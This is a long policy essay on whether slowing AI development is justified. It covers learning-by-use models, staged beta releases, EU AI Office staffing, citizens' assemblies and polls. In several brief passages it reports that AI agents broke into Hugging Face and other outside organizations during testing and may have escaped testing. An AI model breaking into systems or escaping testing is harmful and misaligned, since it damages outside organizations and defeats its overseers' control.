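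Gans's model has two periods. Suppose that in each period the technology brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, damage of 4, and that the second period counts 90% as much as the first. A regulator who could never learn would allow the technology only if the chance of harm were below 25%. Now suppose that full use in the first period reveals any harm, so that everyone can then stop. The first period is worth 1 minus four times the chance of harm, and the second is worth 0.9 times the chance that the technology is safe. The total stays positive until the chance of harm reaches about 39%. A regulator who thinks the chance is 35% should therefore allow the technology, even though its expected damage in the first period, 1.4, exceeds its benefit of 1, because the information gained is worth more than the expected loss of 0.4.

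The answer changes when adoption is irreversible. Gans works out how the chance to learn should affect first-period adoption, compared with a regulator who cannot learn at all:

| | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| **People learn by using the technology** | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| **People learn by studying it** | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists do not change |

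If adoption is irreversible, even a regulator who expects the benefits to exceed the harm limits it, in case the harm turns out to be greater than expected. A pessimistic regulator would otherwise allow no use, but may permit a little to find out whether the pessimism is justified.

Gans argues that laboratory study works well for products that behave the same way in a test as in the world, such as medicines and building materials, but badly when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, AI might discourage students in its first year by making schoolwork harder to assess, then later give them good personal tutoring. A short trial would show only the discouragement.

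Society will learn how much job loss AI causes mostly by using it. No laboratory can establish how many truck drivers will find other work, because that depends on employers, wages and the drivers themselves. It is less clear whether society can reverse the harm. A company can cancel a software subscription in a day and hire again, but a 60-year-old who has retired early may not come back, and a trade school that has closed will not reopen quickly. For displacement, Gans's analysis therefore supports partial adoption rather than full speed or a complete halt, though optimists and pessimists disagree about how much.

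### An example in numbers

Suppose a technology would yield benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, but has a 20% chance of also causing irreversible harm of 400. The expected value of adopting it now is 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 20.

If regulators instead wait a year for a study that is certain to find any harm, they will approve the technology in four cases out of five. Society then gets nine years of benefits, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72. But if nobody learns anything during the year, regulators face the same decision with only nine years of benefits left. Adopting the technology then is worth 90 − 80 = 10, half of what adopting it immediately would have been worth.

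Now suppose people can discover the harm only through use. This takes a year and results in a loss of 40, after which they can stop. Adopting now is then worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (10 − 40) = 74, slightly more than waiting for the study.

The benefits and the 20% risk are the same in every case, so the best choice depends on how people learn. Even a poor study can justify waiting. If the study has a chance s of finding a real harm, waiting is worth 10 + 62s, which exceeds 20 once s is above about 16%. The advantage of learning by use is less secure, because it beats a perfect study only if people stop before the damage reaches 50, an eighth of the full harm. That requires someone who notices the harm early and has the power to end it.

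### Testing on a few people first

Regulators can also allow limited use of an AI system and decide on general release later. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a two-stage release policy. The regulator first compares a new system's expected benefits with its expected harm. If the benefits are larger, the developer may release the system to everyone. If not, the developer may offer it only to a limited number of users, as a beta test. The regulator then uses the results to approve a general release or order the developer to withdraw the system.

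A larger test is more likely to produce useful information but also exposes more people to harm. The best size depends on how the value of the information compares with the expected harm from adding another user. Developers left to themselves would test on too many people, or skip the test, because they count only their own share of the harm and tend to be more optimistic about the risk.

That optimism is also why Guerreiro and his coauthors prefer limits over taxes. If developers agreed with the regulator about the risks and had to pay for all the harm after it happened, they would make the right choices without further rules. But a developer who thinks the danger is close to zero will not expect to pay much. Limited liability makes this worse by capping what a company can be made to pay. The regulator could instead charge for expected harm in advance, but the correct charge depends on what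 the developer privately believes, and developers could lower it by pretending to be pessimistic. A cap on the number of users works whatever the developer believes.

Governments and companies already do similar things. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced sandboxes for financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since followed. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before releasing it more widely. Guerreiro and colleagues regard this as the kind of test their theory predicts, although Anthropic set the limits itself and their policy would leave that decision to a regulator.

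The two-stage policy combines Acemoglu and Lensman's caution with Gans's point that people learn from use. In the numerical example, suppose that the harm is irreversible and that only use reveals it. Regulators could let a tenth of the users have the technology for a year, with a tenth of the benefit and possible harm. If such a trial always reveals a danger, the policy is worth 0.8 × 91 + 0.2 × (1 − 40) = 65, compared with 20 from adopting at once. If the trial has only a one-in-ten chance of revealing a danger, the value falls to about 16, which is worse than adopting at once.

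Guerreiro and his coauthors are stricter about irreversible releases. In their model, testing has no value if a release cannot be undone, so the regulator should allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest. That makes sense when anyone can copy an AI model's files, but less so when a harm affects only the people in the test.

Small trials are also a poor way to measure job displacement. If one freight company in a hundred used driverless trucks, regulators would learn whether the trucks crash but little about what happens to drivers, because those who lost their jobs could apply to the other ninety-nine. A trial that measured displacement well would have to cover a whole region or occupation, and would itself displace many people. The two-stage policy therefore suits fraud, manipulation and cyberattacks better than job loss.

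### Regulators' staff and powers

All these policies need a regulator that can recognize a harm and stop it. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces parts of the European Union's AI Act, has some of the strongest powers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three that it gained over developers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, it can evaluate a model and inspect the source code, and it can require a developer to fix a model, restrict it or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

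The Office has few staff for this work. It has 145 employees, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, often in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put the expected increase at about 40 during 2027, after the new powers took effect. Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, more than twice the two teams' current size.

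More time has not by itself given the EU AI Office a larger staff. In May 2024 the Commission said the Office would have more than 140 employees when it began work that June (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* later counted just over 125 and blamed low pay, slow hiring and pressure to represent the member states. Slower AI development would not have raised that pay. Two years after it opened, the Office had barely passed the number planned for its first month.

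The Office did use those two years to work with companies on a code of practice, which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others signed, and to publish guidelines. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports it, although the panel first met only shortly before enforcement began. These preparations allowed the Office to act soon after its powers took effect. On 24 August 2026, it sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models could pose large-scale risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

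Britain and the United States have relied more on testing by agreement. In 2023 the British government created what is now the AI Security Institute to evaluate advanced models and do research, but did not give it the power to fine developers or block a release. According to Transformer, the institute had £100 million at its launch, compared with €46.5 million for the EU's AI Office, which had more powers. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and asked it to make voluntary testing agreements with companies. Such bodies can learn a good deal about a model, but they depend on other officials to act on what they find. When American officials delayed releases in 2026, they used export controls, which were designed for other purposes.

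None of the three was set up to watch for job loss. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the large-scale risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. The list includes biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, but not unemployment. Evidence about displaced workers is more likely to come from labor ministries and statistical agencies. A slowdown that gives the AI Office time to study cyberattacks will not help workers unless these agencies also use the time.

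Gans discusses a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for building regulatory capacity without waiting for governments to hire. Governments would set the results they want, such as a low accident rate for autonomous vehicles, and license private companies to act as regulators. Developers and other businesses would have to buy the services of one of these companies, which could design tests and change them quickly. Gans accepts that the private regulators might come to serve the businesses that pay them.

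### From proposal to enforcement

Passing a law and putting it into force takes even longer than hiring. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Act came into force in August 2024. Its bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models from August 2025. But the AI Office could not compel those developers to comply until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which cover AI that employers use to hire and manage workers, to December 2027.

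National governments were late as well. Each had until August 2025 to name a single point of contact for its market supervision authorities, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission who theirs was, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). These authorities will enforce much of the Act against companies that build and use high-risk systems, so in many countries the rules may apply before anyone is ready to enforce them.

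Penalties do not necessarily follow soon after enforcement starts. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's first duties taking effect, and later against TikTok and Meta, but it imposed no fines in the first year. It had a larger staff for that work than it has for the AI Act, with years of experience in competition cases.

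Some of this time went into consultation and negotiation, which a legislature should not skip. But the year between when developers' duties began and when the AI Office could enforce them was a choice. It gave companies a grace period, which the Office used to cooperate with them. A government that wanted to act faster could shorten such a period without slowing AI.

Even a faster legislature would struggle to regulate a technology that changes while it debates. During a test in July 2026, before any ordinary release, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Commission is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organizations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*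 (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. If it does not, the EU will have to amend a law whose main powers are only months old. A speed limit on frontier AI development, such as the one Amodei has proposed, would give legislators more time to close this kind of gap before more capable models exposed another.

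## The case from democratic deliberation

Even a regulator with enough staff and strong legal powers needs to know what the public wants. Experts can estimate how many drivers will lose their jobs to autonomous trucks, but they cannot settle whether cheaper freight is worth it. Some supporters of a slowdown think the public should answer such questions before the technology arrives, and has not had time to. Their argument has four steps:

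1. A change as large as the one AI may bring needs the agreement of the people it affects.
2. Their agreement counts for little unless an informed discussion comes first.
3. Such a discussion takes time, and people who rush through it learn too little for their agreement to mean much.
4. AI should therefore advance slowly enough for the discussion to finish while people can still change the outcome.

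The argument is more plausible if "agreement" means a majority decision by people who have heard the main arguments. It cannot mean unanimous consent, because no large change would get that, and neither would a slowdown.

The last step assumes that some effects of AI are hard to undo. If none were, people could use AI first and vote on it later, as Gans's model implies.

### The all-affected principle

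The first step rests on what political theorists call the all-affected principle, which holds that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the intuition that democracy lets people reduce the risks they face together by giving them a say in the decisions that shape their lives. Without that say, they are exposed to forces they barely control.

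The philosopher Robert Goodin takes the principle furthest. In *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011), he distinguishes a democracy's range, meaning who gets to vote, from its scope, meaning what they vote on. He thinks that in an ideal world the range would be unlimited, but the scope would still have limits.

It is hard to limit a vote to the people the decision affects, because whom it affects depends on what the voters choose, and that depends on who the voters are. If Americans vote to let companies sell AI agents abroad, the decision affects office workers in India, whereas a vote against it might not. To be sure of including everyone with a stake, a democracy would have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, and for AI that is nearly everybody.

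Limits on scope matter because people constantly affect each other in ways that don't entitle anyone to a vote. A new bakery can ruin the one next door, but hardly anyone thinks the older baker should get a vote on whether it opens. Much the same is true when a freight company buys driverless trucks. Supporters of a slowdown therefore need a reason to treat AI differently, and the best one is its scale. Unlike a new bakery, AI that did most office work would affect public institutions by changing what schools should teach and how governments raise money, and democracies already decide those matters collectively.

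People can also have a say in a decision without voting on it directly, through representatives, unions or public hearings, so the principle does not require a referendum on every new model.

### Speed and the separation of powers

Scheuerman's *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004) argues that rapid social change upsets the balance between the branches of government. The executive exists partly to react quickly, while legislatures and courts are supposed to be slower and more thoughtful. When events speed up, the executive can keep pace more easily than the other branches, so it gains power at their expense.

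American AI policy in 2026 fits this pattern. Officials delayed Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with export controls, which they could apply without a new law. At the end of September President Trump met the heads of leading AI companies, but a month later there was still no federal AI law, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). The same reasoning applies to companies, which can act faster than any ministry.

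However, legislatures can also be slow for reasons unrelated to technology, such as divided party control. *SLOMODEMO*, Van Kersbergen's research proposal on how acceleration affects democracies, describes the theory of social acceleration as rich but lacking in causal and empirical precision. It adds that political scientists have paid little attention to how acceleration affects a democracy's ability to solve problems.

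A slowdown could make the imbalance worse if a president imposed it through export controls. Scheuerman's analysis better supports a slowdown that a legislature chooses, or one that gives it time to choose, than slowing AI by any available means.

### Sanders, the Statement and Amodei

Bernie Sanders has made the argument most directly. In December 2025 he was probably the first member of Congress to endorse a national halt to data center construction. He said it would "give democracy a chance to catch up" (Davidson, 2025, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*). After Denver announced its own moratorium in February 2026, Sanders called for "serious public debate and democratic oversight" in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* and objected to a handful of billionaires making the decisions. He doesn't explain in either statement how anyone would know that democracy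 had caught up.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in." The institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories as different as the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

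The Statement proposes a moratorium on superintelligence until there is both scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public buy-in. These conditions are independent. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the public could still refuse it, for example to keep their jobs. But the Statement does not specify how strong the buy-in must be, which public has to give it, or who would measure it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, described it as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures, which leaves out public buy-in.

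Deliberation has a smaller part in Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he mainly wants companies to have time to make their models safe. He adds that society "must have a say in how this technology is used" and presents the extra time for public deliberation as a further benefit of pacing. He does not make the pace depend on what the public concludes.

### What Americans tell pollsters

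In an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll of 2,140 American adults on September 24–28, 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans answered "too fast." About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to protect the country's workers. One of them, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock.

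Other questions produced majorities of different sizes. In March 2026, 66% of Americans agreed with the pollster Ipsos that AI development needs to slow down, according to the *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from the advocacy group Public Citizen. That figure may be a little high, because some people agree with almost any statement a pollster offers. At the end of September, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about companies building superintelligent AI, defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos reports that 58% opposed this. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarizes another September poll as showing a desire to slow AI development but not stop it.

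Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in November 2021 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and it was 52% again in June 2026, in a survey of 3,488 adults. The answers hardly changed in those three years even though AI improved greatly, so the concern is probably not a passing reaction to the news. But it may reflect a general feeling about technology more than anything people have learned about AI.

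Many voters who want AI to slow down care more about other issues. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, commissioned by an organization that the politician Alex Bores launched. Half of them said AI was moving too fast, and Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public should decide its future. Yet the voters polled ranked AI last among 13 issues. The AP-NORC question also left out any downsides of going slower, such as a later cure for a disease, so the 64% may include people who would change their minds if they had to accept one.

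In November 2026, Americans voted to restrict data centers. CNBC counted 41 such local measures in ten states, according to Political Wire. Unlike answers to a poll, these votes had consequences for the places that held them. But they concerned land, water and electricity as well as AI, and were probably held in towns where opponents had already organized. The results are good evidence that people will restrict AI infrastructure near their homes when they get the chance, but much weaker evidence of what the whole country would decide about the pace of AI.

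### What people conclude after discussion

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are meant to show what people would think if they knew more. In a citizens' assembly, a few dozen people chosen by lottery question experts over several days and write recommendations. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a larger random sample, give them balanced briefings and small-group discussions, and then survey them again. The better polls also survey a control group of similar people who do not take part.

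EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland. The center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 random addresses. It received survey responses from 734 people, 177 of whom were willing to attend for four days. The organizers drew 40 of them in a lottery weighted to reflect the population. On the first weekend of November 2025, the members learned how AI works and questioned experts and two members of parliament. Two weeks later they settled on five issues and wrote 20 proposals.

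The members thought AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics," which is the premise of the argument for a slowdown, but they did not propose one. Instead, they called on the authorities to act without delay. They proposed a federal AI office, changes to unemployment insurance, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. In an exit survey, they reported on average a more favorable view of AI than before, a statistically significant change.

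That shift is hard to interpret, because the assembly had no control group and an AI research center ran it. One of the center's professors gave the introductory lecture, and one of the proposals was for lasting public funding for AI research at institutions including EPFL. The members did not feel pushed, and rated the center's neutrality 9.8 out of 11.

An experiment with a control group supports the same conclusion. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, people who learned about specific uses of AI in decision-making became more supportive of them overall. In a deliberative poll on chatbots, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that the views of people who had used AI and people who had not generally moved closer together. In November 2025, the lab polled 503 people in the United States and India after they deliberated about AI agents, which act on a user's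 behalf. *People Shaping AI*, the lab's account, reports that participants were wary of agents in medicine and finance but open to them with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve each action before it becomes final. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies were partners in the project, though outside academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials.

Some evidence suggests that opinions shift in these discussions for good reasons. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that groups tended to move toward a proposal after participants voiced support for it. The effect was stronger when participants justified their views well, but not when their arguments were merely new. This supports the second step of the argument, since discussion seems to do more than spread whatever people say most often.

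This evidence is awkward for anyone who expects deliberation to lead to a slowdown. The Stanford participants discussed products and their safeguards, so their answers do not show what they would have decided about frontier development. But people who want to delay AI until the public has deliberated have to accept that the public may approve of it.

### From an assembly to a law in force

The discussions are short, and most of the time goes into what comes before and after them. The Swiss assembly met for four days. A 78-member assembly on AI in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia met on eight days between 17 April and 23 June 2026, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*. EPFL published its assembly's report three months after the last session, and passing a law takes much longer.

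Colorado's legislature passed an AI law in 2024 that was to take effect in February 2026, but later postponed enforcement to the end of June, according to Government Technology. A working group was preparing changes to the law before the new date arrived.

The table gives estimates of how long the whole process might take. The slow column is guided by the Swiss and German assemblies and the European Union's AI Act, with an assumed six months for preparation. The fast column is for a legislature that treats the matter as urgent.

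| Stage | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit members and prepare briefings | 3 months | 6 months |
| Hold the assembly | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Write and publish its report | 1 month | 3 months |
| Draft, debate and pass a law | 12 months | 40 months |
| Prepare for enforcement | 6 months | 24 months |
| **Total** | **Just under 2 years** | **Over 6 years** |

Amodei hopes slowing down could gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. That would be enough time to hold an assembly and write a bill, but the legislature would have to act quickly for the law to be in force by then.

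So far, public discussion has often come too late to shape the main AI laws. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which the legislature had passed the year before. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. In Belgium, 60 randomly chosen people met to discuss Europe's future with AI a few weeks before the European Parliament's final debate on the AI Act, according to Democracy Technologies (2024).

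A government could save some of this time without slowing AI. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent British assembly on AI, which would not have to start from nothing for each new question.

Discussion among the wider public is the hardest part of deliberation to shorten. Four days were enough for 40 people in Lausanne to form a considered view, but their neighbors did not hear the experts or argue with each other. A country discusses an issue through its newspapers, workplaces and election campaigns, and American voters choose a new Congress only every two years. The claim that deliberation takes time is therefore weak for assemblies but much stronger for the public as a whole.

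### Polls and consent

In a poll of Americans by the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and only 5% supported the present unregulated kind. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, complained that AI developers had never asked humanity whether their work was acceptable. "We did," he added, though the poll sampled only Americans. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from the 5% figure that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, but his 95% includes respondents who had no opinion.

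Critics can use the argument for deliberation against such polls. If people's agreement to AI counts only after an informed discussion, the same is true of their agreement to a slowdown. The Swiss members came to see AI differently within two weeks, so people's first answers are a poor guide to what they would think after deliberating.

Supporters can reply that the polls need only show that Americans have not agreed to the present pace. The AP-NORC result is fairly good evidence of that, even if nobody knows what pace they would choose after discussion. Similarly, a surgeon should wait when a patient asks for time to think about an operation, even though the patient has not refused it. But this reply justifies waiting only while somebody is organizing the discussion.

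### When legislatures do nothing

A second objection is that democracies have already decided. Americans elected a president who opposes slowing AI because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and Congress could have overruled him but did not. Voters who rank AI last among their concerns should expect their representatives to deal with other issues first. On this view, people demand more deliberation because they dislike what ordinary democratic deliberation has produced.

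The objection is right that inaction can be a choice. If Congress debated a slowdown and voted it down, supporters of the process argument would have to accept the result, at least until the next election. But a legislature that has not voted may have decided against a proposal or may never have considered it. In a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 74% of adults said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. Elections give them little chance to act on that opinion. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party would do a good job. Lobbying may also explain some of the inaction.

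The speed of AI gives supporters a better reply. A legislature that leaves an ordinary industry alone has a fair idea of what it is permitting. But a Congress that declined to regulate chatbots in 2023 did not approve of agents that could break into another company's computers in 2026. If AI developed more slowly, inaction would be easier to read as consent, because the technology legislators had decided to tolerate would still be roughly the same a year later.

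### Votes across borders

The all-affected principle also creates a problem for the people who rely on it, because if everyone whom AI affects should have a say, an American majority has no right to set the pace for the world. A slowdown in the United States could delay medicines for patients in Nigeria, and full-speed development could eliminate office jobs in the Philippines, but neither group votes in American elections. Warren notes that the principle often conflicts with the usual view of political membership.

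One response is to give the vote to those who must obey the law instead of those it affects. American law binds American developers, so Americans would decide. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, reconstruct this principle sympathetically but find that even its best version has serious difficulties. They suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle, which would still have to supplement it, so the foreign patients and office workers would again have a claim.

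Even within one country, it is unclear how much each vote should count. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, examine several rules, including one that weights each person's vote by how much the decision affects them. Suppose a country votes on autonomous trucks, and each of 2 million drivers has 50 times as much at stake as each of 200 million shoppers. The drivers are about 1% of the electorate, but weighting gives them a third of the voting power. They would still lose if every shopper voted for cheaper freight. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed another rule, which gives everyone the same total voting power but lets them use more of it on the decisions they care about most, so drivers could save theirs for the vote on trucks.

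No government is about to adopt either rule, or to let foreigners vote on its AI policy. Supporters of a slowdown can answer that the objection applies even more strongly to the current arrangement, in which a few companies set the pace and almost nobody affected has a vote. A decision by 200 million voters would still exclude most of humanity, but it would exclude far fewer people than a decision by a few boards of directors. Governments could also consult people abroad without giving them a vote, as the Stanford deliberation did on a small scale by including Indians. This comparison favors letting an elected legislature decide, whether it chooses to slow down or to go at full speed.

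## The case for preparing faster instead of slowing down

Many critics of a slowdown agree that society is unprepared for AI, but they think governments lack urgency and plans rather than time, and that a delay would not supply either. A legislature that voted to slow AI would still have to help displaced workers and give its regulators staff and powers, and it could start on both without slowing AI.

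### The use of extra time

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense then, because the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers had little to study. He compares studying them to investigating human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

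He changed his answer because the models have changed, and he now calls them "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He also thinks the work has become urgent, because AI began speeding up its own development around the summer of 2026 and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. He would use the time to work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend.

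Extra time would help alignment researchers, who have experiments waiting to be run. It would do less for a truck driver who needs to know which occupation to train for, or for a labor ministry with no budget for retraining. Anyone who wants more time for adaptation has to explain what each group would do with it and who would pay.

Legislatures are the hardest case. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that a few years earlier most policymakers judged AI by what it could do at the time and saw it as something like the latest consumer app. They became more open to action after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. If legislatures respond only to dangers they can see, a pause in 2023 would have delayed not only the danger but also the evidence that made them more willing to act.

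An example shows when this objection holds. Suppose AI eliminates 100,000 jobs a year at first, and the number doubles every year. Congress notices when it reaches 400,000, after two years, and takes three more years to pass a law. By then AI is eliminating 3.2 million jobs a year. With a two-year pause at the start, Congress notices after four years and acts after seven, when the number is again 3.2 million. If there is no pause but the losses double every two years, Congress notices and acts on those same later dates, but the number is only about 1.1 million when it acts. The objection is strong against a pause that comes before anyone is paying attention, but much weaker against a slower pace once the harm is visible.

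Legislatures sometimes act early. The European Commission proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT existed. Before Mythos appeared, California, New York and Illinois passed laws requiring AI companies to be more open about safety. The best test of the objection is how governments used the extra time they secured for other industries.

### Relief and the incentive to prepare

Transition relief includes delays, exemptions and compensation for people who lose from a change in rules or technology. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that governments should generally not provide it. Investors normally bear the risk that the world will change, which gives them a reason to look ahead, and Kaplow thought the risk of a new law was much like any other. People who expect relief look ahead less, and people who dislike the risk can insure against it.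 Kaplow also thought that applying a desirable rule retroactively might be justified. Adler writes in *Legal Transitions* that the article overturned the conventional view of the subject.

Suppose a driving school is considering a $1 million training yard that would bring in $150,000 a year for ten years. The owner sees a 60% chance that the legislature will allow driverless trucks after four years, which would make the yard worthless. Ignoring interest, the yard would bring in $1.5 million if the law stays the same and $600,000 if it changes. The expected revenue is $960,000, which is less than the yard would cost, so the owner does not build it.

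Now suppose everyone expects the legislature to give drivers three extra years before the trucks arrive. The yard would then earn $1.05 million even if the law changed, and the average would rise to $1.23 million. The owner builds the yard, and the school trains more people for an occupation that will probably disappear. After three years, there are more drivers to displace, and they can ask for another extension.

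Unlike the school's owner, who can still decide not to build, a driver who trained in 1998 cannot go back and choose another career. Relief does not distort decisions people made before they could foresee the danger. Even specialists find AI's effects hard to foresee. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, says economists are "driving in the fog," according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

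Kaplow's argument is much stronger for a person who enrolls in the driving school in 2026, after years of news about driverless trucks. This favors relief that depends on when someone entered the occupation. Trebilcock points out in *The political economy of policy transitions* that governments often make this distinction when they tighten a profession's entry requirements and exempt existing members. A government could likewise limit severance or wage supplements to drivers who qualified before a certain date, whereas delaying driverless trucks would protect every driver, including those who had just enrolled.

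Workers also have trouble buying insurance against the loss of an occupation. The people most eager to buy it would be those who knew their jobs were in danger, so the insurer would have to raise its price, and customers with safer jobs would leave. Economists call this adverse selection. Adler notes that government insurance or compensation may be justified where insurance markets fail in this way, and that Kaplow qualified his own argument similarly. In a formal model, Kaplow found government relief inefficient even when private insurance has a different flaw, that insured people take fewer precautions. A government program would share that flaw, but it can overcome adverse selection by covering everyone.

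### Losers who can block reform

Even if relief is wasteful, a government may need to offer it to pass reforms. Michael Trebilcock, a law professor at the University of Toronto, makes this case in *Dealing with Losers*. According to an excerpt in Policy Options, the book's seven case studies show how easing the costs of transition makes reform politically feasible. He thinks economists too often assume that exposing a wasteful policy will lead politicians to abolish it, or conclude that interest groups make reform impossible.

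*How to take the sting out of policy transitions* (Trebilcock, 2015) describes how Britain compensated plantation owners when it abolished slavery. The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 gave them £20 million, almost 40% of the government's budget. At first it freed only children under six. Other enslaved people became "apprentices," who were to gain their freedom in two stages, in 1838 and 1840. William Wilberforce and many other abolitionists accepted these terms because plantation owners were powerful in the House of Lords. Relief of this kind can therefore go to those who are able to block a reform instead of those with the best moral claim.

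Trebilcock's treatment of Canadian dairy farming comes closer to answering Kaplow. Canada limits milk production through quotas, which farmers buy and sell. In 2015 the average farmer's quota was worth almost $2 million, and the system cost a family of four about $420 a year. Abolishing it overnight would wipe out much of the farmers' wealth. Trebilcock recommends phasing it out and paying farmers part of what they originally paid for their quotas, rather than the current market value, so that they don't profit from the recent rise in price.

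AI differs from these reforms because it mostly spreads without a vote. A freight company can buy scheduling software without asking anyone, so the clerks it replaces have no reform to block. People who stand to lose from AI have more power where it needs permission, such as for building data centers or running driverless trucks on public roads. Amodei expects more indirect resistance, like the hostility to data centers, unless society finds convincing answers to people's economic anxieties. On this reasoning, letting AI spread requires some relief for the people it harms, but that relief can be money instead of delay.

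### The cost of forgone benefits

Slower progress also means losing some of AI's benefits. Suppose AI would raise a household's annual income from $80,000 to $88,000 over twenty years, by $400 each year. If this starts a year late, the household earns $400 less in each of those twenty years than it otherwise would have. The total loss is $8,000, or about $5,400 in today's money at an interest rate of 4%. A one-year delay therefore costs roughly one year of the full benefit, even though the first year's benefit would have been only $400.

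The loss from slowing AI depends almost entirely on how much AI will eventually achieve, which nobody knows. Lehr and Restrepo give a firmer figure for an earlier technology, a welfare loss of 0.42% from slower progress in routine automation. That loss is modest, but AI could change far more than routine automation did. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, the largest losses from delay would be deaths rather than lost income.

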